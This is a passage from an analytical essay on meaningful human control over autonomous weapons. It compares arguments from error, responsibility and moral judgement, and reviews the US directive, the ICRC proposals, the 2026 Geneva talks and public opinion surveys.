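Amoroso and Tamburrini object that planning helps with targets the planners already know about, but not with ones that appear after launch. This seems right, though the difference is one of degree. If analysts identify a bridge in the morning, the identification will almost certainly still be correct that afternoon, but a road that was empty an hour ago may now have a school bus on it. Planning-stage control can satisfy the arguments from responsibility and error as long as the facts behind the plan are likely to hold. It satisfies the argument from moral judgement only if the planners considered the people the weapon then attacks.

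### Command instead of control

Devitt proposes advance control directives for three situations in which a supervisor watching in real time may be of little use. Many machines may be acting at once, a machine may act too fast for anyone to follow, or it may do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention, as with an undersea drone that crosses an ocean at a few knots. She leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for an advance authorisation to meet legal and ethical concerns.

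Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, base their version on mission command, a common practice in Western armies in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. Hepworth and colleagues argue that control often requires a continuous radio link, which an enemy can jam, and that waiting for a human loses the speed that armies want from autonomy. A commander would instead give a machine her intent and the limits on its actions.

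Their example is an imaginary uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to consult her about any change that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends her a message, but it is in a communications dead zone, so it takes the detour without waiting for a reply. She approves the detour when the message arrives.

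This is sensible behaviour for an ambulance. But if an armed vehicle exceeded its limits to attack someone, approval afterwards would come too late to protect the victim. The example is therefore a much better argument for letting machines choose routes than for letting them choose targets. Hepworth and colleagues also place accountability with the whole military unit. That fits how armies work, but it won't satisfy the tracing condition unless at least one person in the unit understands the machine and accepts that others may blame them for what it does.

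### Certification before use

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that asking someone to intervene in the last seconds sets them up to fail, because they are under stress, have too much information to absorb, and need about half a second to react even when paying full attention. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over Iraq mistook two American Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and killed all 26 people on board.

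Cummings proposes two layers of certification. Senior officials certify that a target is lawful and under what conditions. Engineers, manufacturers and the military certify that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than humans could in similar circumstances. She says a Tomahawk missile attacking a well-mapped building meets the second standard, but in 2019 she thought no weapon that relied on machine learning to recognise moving targets did, or soon would. She would also abolish the legal protection that American manufacturers have when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield, so that those who certify a weapon face consequences if it fails.

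Certification suits the argument from error because people do the checking when they have time to think, but certifiers also make mistakes. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the intelligence agency that supplied the coordinates had used faulty maps and the review had missed the error. A late check is unreliable, but it can catch an error that every earlier check has missed. In the same war, the F-15E crew, who had a live picture, steered their weapon away from a church seconds before impact.

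A court can also use certification to establish who approved what. Certification satisfies the argument from moral judgement only when the officials have considered a specific target and the people in it. If they certify "enemy soldiers in this valley", the machine selects which people to attack.

### A ship's missile defence

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire at incoming missiles by themselves while a human supervises. On a warship far from any air route, for example, the crew control such a system by setting the rules for firing, switching it on, and switching it off when circumstances change.

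For a ship's missile defence system, the three arguments largely agree that Level 4 supervision is enough. Approving each shot would take too long, so a human can best prevent errors by keeping track of what else is in the sky. The captain who activates the system can answer for it if she knows its limits and the local air traffic. And as long as the only targets are missiles, nobody on board has to decide whether a person should die.

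If the ship moves under a busy air route, its computer may mistake a passenger aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot mistook the Tornado for one. A system described as a defence against objects may still hit people, because the description covers only its intended targets. The argument from error then supports a human check on anything that could be an aircraft, if there is time. If there isn't, someone must decide beforehand how much risk to passengers is acceptable to protect the crew, which is a moral judgement even though no target is yet in view.

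### A loitering munition over a town

Suppose a commander wants to send munitions over the town where the classifier flagged 49 civilians and 19 combatants. She can easily meet the requirement set by the argument from responsibility. If she has read the test results, understands that most of the people the weapon flags will be civilians, and signs the order anyway, she is to blame for the civilians' deaths, so there is no responsibility gap.

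The argument from error requires much stricter supervision. When combatants are in a town, the best protection against error is not to launch the weapon there, or to wait until they leave. If the commander has to launch while they are still there, each attack needs a supervisor who has independent information and catches nearly all the wrong targets.

The argument from moral judgement requires someone to look at each person and decide whether to attack, even if the classifier makes almost no mistakes. That requirement would apply to the 19 combatants as well as the 49 civilians. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, the human targets, the civilians nearby and the weapon's ability to loiter all point to level 1 or 2.

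### A drone that loses its link

An operator watches a truck through a drone's camera, sees armed enemy soldiers climb in, and orders an attack. Eight seconds before impact, jamming cuts the link, and software steers the drone the rest of the way.

If the operator knew this might happen, he is as responsible for the attack as a gunner is for a shell. He has also considered the people he is attacking, which satisfies Sparrow's argument from respect. It does not fully satisfy Leveringhaus's argument, because for eight seconds nobody can spare soldiers who jump out with their hands up.

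The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, proposed in 2014 that humans must always be able to abort an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody could recall a thrown rock, and that this rule would ban most weapons in history. Their objection shows that the rule is too strict as a condition for every lawful attack. The ability to abort may still be valuable where engineers can provide it, and the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions.

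Under the argument from error, the supervision required depends on how much can change in eight seconds and what the drone does if it loses sight of the truck. If it is allowed to switch to another vehicle, it is selecting a new target that the operator's decision doesn't cover. It should come down somewhere harmless instead, and do the same if the link fails before he has approved anything. If the link fails ten minutes before impact, his approval rests on a view of the truck that is badly out of date by the time the drone hits.

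### When the requirements conflict

The arguments conflict most sharply when a human decision makes the outcome worse. In an invented example, an armed machine guards a checkpoint where 10 of every 100 vehicles that rush the barrier carry bombs. Acting alone, the machine makes two errors per 100 vehicles: it misses one bomber and fires on one civilian car.

The army then requires a supervisor to approve each shot. He refuses to fire on the civilian car, but he also hesitates too long over three of the nine bombers. The checkpoint now makes four errors instead of two, and all four are missed bombs. If each bomb kills five people and the civilian car holds two, the number of victims rises from 7 to 20.

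No machine now kills anyone without a human decision, and no innocent driver dies at the army's hands. Someone who regards killing by machine as an absolute violation of dignity would keep the supervisor. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think the wrong can be outweighed, so they might remove him. Leveringhaus might too. The argument from error supports removing him unless the army can make him better at the job, for example by moving the first barrier 200 metres up the road to give him more time to decide.

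A supervisor who can only veto the machine's attacks cannot add wrongful ones, but a supervisor who can also order attacks the machine has rejected can add them by mistake.

The arguments from responsibility and dignity can also conflict. Having a human approve each strike may seem to respect the target, but an operator who sees only a label and a button becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a decision they had little control over. It would be fairer to blame the commander who chose the area and accepted the error rate, though she may never have seen the person who died.

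An army can divide supervision among several people. Engineers can test the weapon, a commander can set its limits and answer for using it, and a supervisor can judge each attack on a person. But each may assume that one of the others has checked for a serious fault. The commander should therefore see the engineers' test results before ordering the weapon's use, and the supervisor should know what limits she set and why.

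## What military directives and treaty talks require

Governments seldom say which of the three arguments persuaded them, but their rules usually show it. A duty to test a weapon in realistic conditions guards against error. A rule that a person must consider every killing, however accurate the weapon, is hard to explain without the argument from moral judgement.

The reason behind a rule also affects how lawyers later interpret it. A treaty's preamble is part of the context for reading its terms, so Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, want the preamble of any treaty on autonomous weapons to give the ethical and legal reasons for human control. If preventing mistakes were the only reason given, a country with a very accurate weapon could argue that the weapon no longer needed human control.

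### The American directive

In its 2023 directive, the US Department of Defense requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define an appropriate level. American diplomats have said in Geneva that the level can vary with the weapon and the mission. They hold that a person can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each attack.

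Most of the directive is about error. Its stated purpose is to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from the operator. It must also have an interface that operators can understand.

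The US Defense Department's directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The department exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but only if their targets are objects. A sentry gun that selected people as targets would therefore need approval, though the directive does not ban it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

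The argument from responsibility has a smaller place in the directive. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and obey the law of war, but the directive does not require anyone to consider the particular person a weapon is about to kill.

### The Geneva principles

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. In 2019 its group of government experts adopted 11 guiding principles, most of which it had agreed on in 2018.

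Responsibility is the most prominent of the three reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote the 2018 wording that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained". The 2019 list states that accountability cannot pass to machines and calls for a responsible chain of human command. The idea was still in the draft that the experts were discussing in March 2026, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed its inclusion in *Box V* (2026).

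Other principles deal with error through risk assessments and legal reviews of new weapons. In 2019 the group added the principle that interaction between humans and machines should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law. The introduction to the list mentions ethical perspectives, but no principle mentions dignity or requires a human to decide on each killing. One principle is that policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human. Robillard would welcome this, since he denies that the weapon decides anything.

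States that disagree on most other points could accept these principles because the principles do not specify what a responsible human must do. For example, a commander who launches a Harpy and an officer who approves each of its attacks both retain responsibility, but in different senses.

### What the Red Cross wants to ban

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states to adopt new law that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict well enough, ban those that target people, and restrict all others. It repeated the request in *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024) and again in November 2026.

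The ICRC's reasons for wanting to ban autonomous weapons that target people have shifted in emphasis. In 2021 it cited ethical considerations as well as the protection of civilians and of soldiers who are hors de combat. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) relied mainly on practical risks. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police would use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

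The proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and weapons whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location, use or intended use, and they can lose that status. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers but has gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. This restriction would stop an army from sending a munition to look for buses, but it would not have saved the children on the school bus, because the munition misidentified the bus as an armoured vehicle.

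Both proposals fit the argument from error better than the argument from moral judgement. A munition that destroys a tank usually kills the crew too, possibly without any human having considered them. The ICRC's wording allows this because a tank is an object. Amoroso and Tamburrini instead want a human to approve attacks on inhabited vehicles and buildings as well as on people in the open.

After the November conference, the ICRC used more openly moral language. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) quotes the ICRC's long-standing demand that states never leave life-or-death decisions to machines. Taken literally, that demand would also protect the tank's crew.

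### The elements agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the Geneva experts agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a possible instrument. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result at a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains an automatic, unofficial transcript of that meeting.

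The elements first describe lethal autonomous weapons and state that humanitarian law applies to them. They require control and human judgement so that the use of these weapons complies with the law, and they specify how people exercise that control. States should reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and people must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The elements also include measures on responsibility and accountability.

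The experts thus accepted much of the arguments from error and responsibility. But they required human judgement as a means of obeying the law, whereas Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that whoever decides to kill should do so for the right reasons. Panama's delegate regretted that the report left out ethical considerations. Italy's delegate described human judgement and control as exercised "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could include a commander's choices before launch, which the Dutch government called the "wider loop" in 2016.

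A July draft had been more demanding in at least some respects. According to the ICRC's working paper, the draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also included detailed practical measures for human control and called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of some of the guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice.

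France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, accountability in practice, and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. These limits matter most to the argument from responsibility, because a weapon that changes its own mission resembles the learning machines that worried Matthias.

The elements are not binding. In a United Nations transcript from 4 September, Türkiye stated its understanding that they create no new legal obligations and do not alter existing ones.

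### The November conference

The parties to the convention then met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. According to Khaama Press, which relayed a Reuters report, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

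The compromise gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and in 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. ABC Color nonetheless described the outcome as an agreement to open formal negotiations.

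Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. After the previous review conference, in 2021, the ICRC had also spoken of missed opportunities.

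The mandate's emphasis on applying humanitarian law suits states that want to clarify existing rules. A ban on targeting people would add a new rule, because an army may now attack enemy soldiers with any lawful weapon. The mandate's "other possible measures" may allow such a ban, but only if every party agrees.

In its statement on the outcome, the ICRC urged states to act on a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved the resolution containing that call in October. The ICRC's description of the resolution mentions only "an instrument", so the 163 states did not necessarily support a binding treaty. At the conference, which fewer states could join, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, according to Anews.

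### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full and that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with it. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it should take.

The United States was more open to further work. It praised the agreed elements and asked for more time to explain how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and when states should review modified ones. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they meet their obligations. India was willing to continue the discussions but warned against stigmatising new technology or hindering legitimate research.

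A serious argument supports these positions. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires precautions, whatever weapon an army uses. If machines come to identify targets more accurately than soldiers, a ban based on the machines of 2026 could lead to more civilian deaths. And an army that ignores the present rules might also ignore a new treaty.

Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much to each state. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. Under Russia's approach, one state could require a person to approve each attack while another counted a commander's choice of search area as enough, and both could claim that humans were in control. A treaty could also settle questions in advance, such as how long a munition may search a road without a new check for civilians, that a court would otherwise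 have to decide after people had died.

Supporters can also point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before any army had used them widely. But armies could give up these lasers without losing much, whereas many now see autonomous weapons as central to future wars.

The strength of the case for a treaty depends partly on which argument for supervision one accepts. Someone who worries only about error could be satisfied with existing law if states tested their weapons honestly, kept them away from civilians and published enough for others to check. Someone concerned about responsibility would want more than existing law because of the gaps in criminal and state liability, although national laws could fill some of them. Someone who thinks a machine should never select a person to kill cannot rely on existing law at all, because it does not specify who or what must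 decide to attack a lawful target.

If the consensus rule continues to block a treaty, its supporters could negotiate one elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. South Africa wants a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, and South Korea said that splitting them would weaken the effort to involve all the major states. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention, and most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

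### The Martens clause

Some campaigners argue that the law already takes account of the public's moral objections. They rely on the Martens clause, which Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed at the Hague Peace Conference in 1899. In the First Additional Protocol, the clause provides that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants are still protected by principles derived from custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

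Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause adds to existing law. On a narrow reading, it only prevents states from claiming that anything not banned by treaty is lawful. On a broad reading, a weapon may be unlawful because it offends the public conscience, even if it breaks no other rule. Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons would fail the clause's standards, and in 2021 it predicted that "public revulsion" would eventually bring about a treaty.

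Even the broad reading requires some way of finding out what the public conscience dictates. Either a majority of governments or a majority of people in opinion polls might express it, and the two may disagree. Opposition to autonomous weapons also has to rest on a moral judgement to count as conscience, so objecting that they cost too much would not qualify.

### What surveys have found

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

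The fully autonomous system received the lowest average rating of any use in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. It would therefore be inaccurate to say that the public rejects this use. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met stronger principled opposition than the defensive system they described.

They also asked whether participants objected to lethal autonomy in principle, for example by agreeing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This objection was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. It predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support about four times as strongly. People who saw more risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, perhaps because they thought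 their country would need the technology if its rivals had it.

The survey cannot show which of the three arguments persuades people. Its questions about principle covered only moral objections, and it did not vary how often the weapon made mistakes or whether anyone would be held responsible for them. Jungherr and colleagues cite Horowitz and Maxey (2026), who found that some people oppose the weapons out of moral conviction while others would change their minds if the weapons worked well enough.

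Experiments also suggest that much of the opposition depends on the circumstances. In a 2016 study, Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them to protect American troops. Kneer and Christen's participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong with a human or an AI pilot, so they don't seem to have treated killing by machine as a further wrong. However, the bombing was so clearly wrong in both versions that a small difference might not have shown.

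A better test would describe the same attack to everyone but independently vary how often the weapon errs, whether an officer would stand trial for a wrongful death, and whether a person approved the strike. If opposition stayed strong when the weapon was accurate and the officer accountable, but fell when a person approved the strike, that would be good evidence that people care about who makes the decision.

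### Opinion as evidence

Even that result would not show that the argument from moral judgement is sound. People can share a mistaken moral belief, and few survey participants have heard the best objections to their own view. Someone who agrees that lethal autonomous weapons are "morally unacceptable" also hasn't said why. If they object because they believe machines make more mistakes than soldiers, better evidence about machines could refute their objection.

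Jungherr and colleagues also did not survey Ukraine, Russia or Israel, and people who live under drone attack may weigh the dangers differently from those who do not.

Public opinion matters more to Sparrow's argument from convention, in which the killing is disrespectful partly because of what people think of it. An average rating near the middle of the scale is a problem for that argument, since a convention needs fairly wide agreement. Opinion also matters to governments deciding whether to sign a treaty, because a rule that voters support is harder to abandon in wartime.
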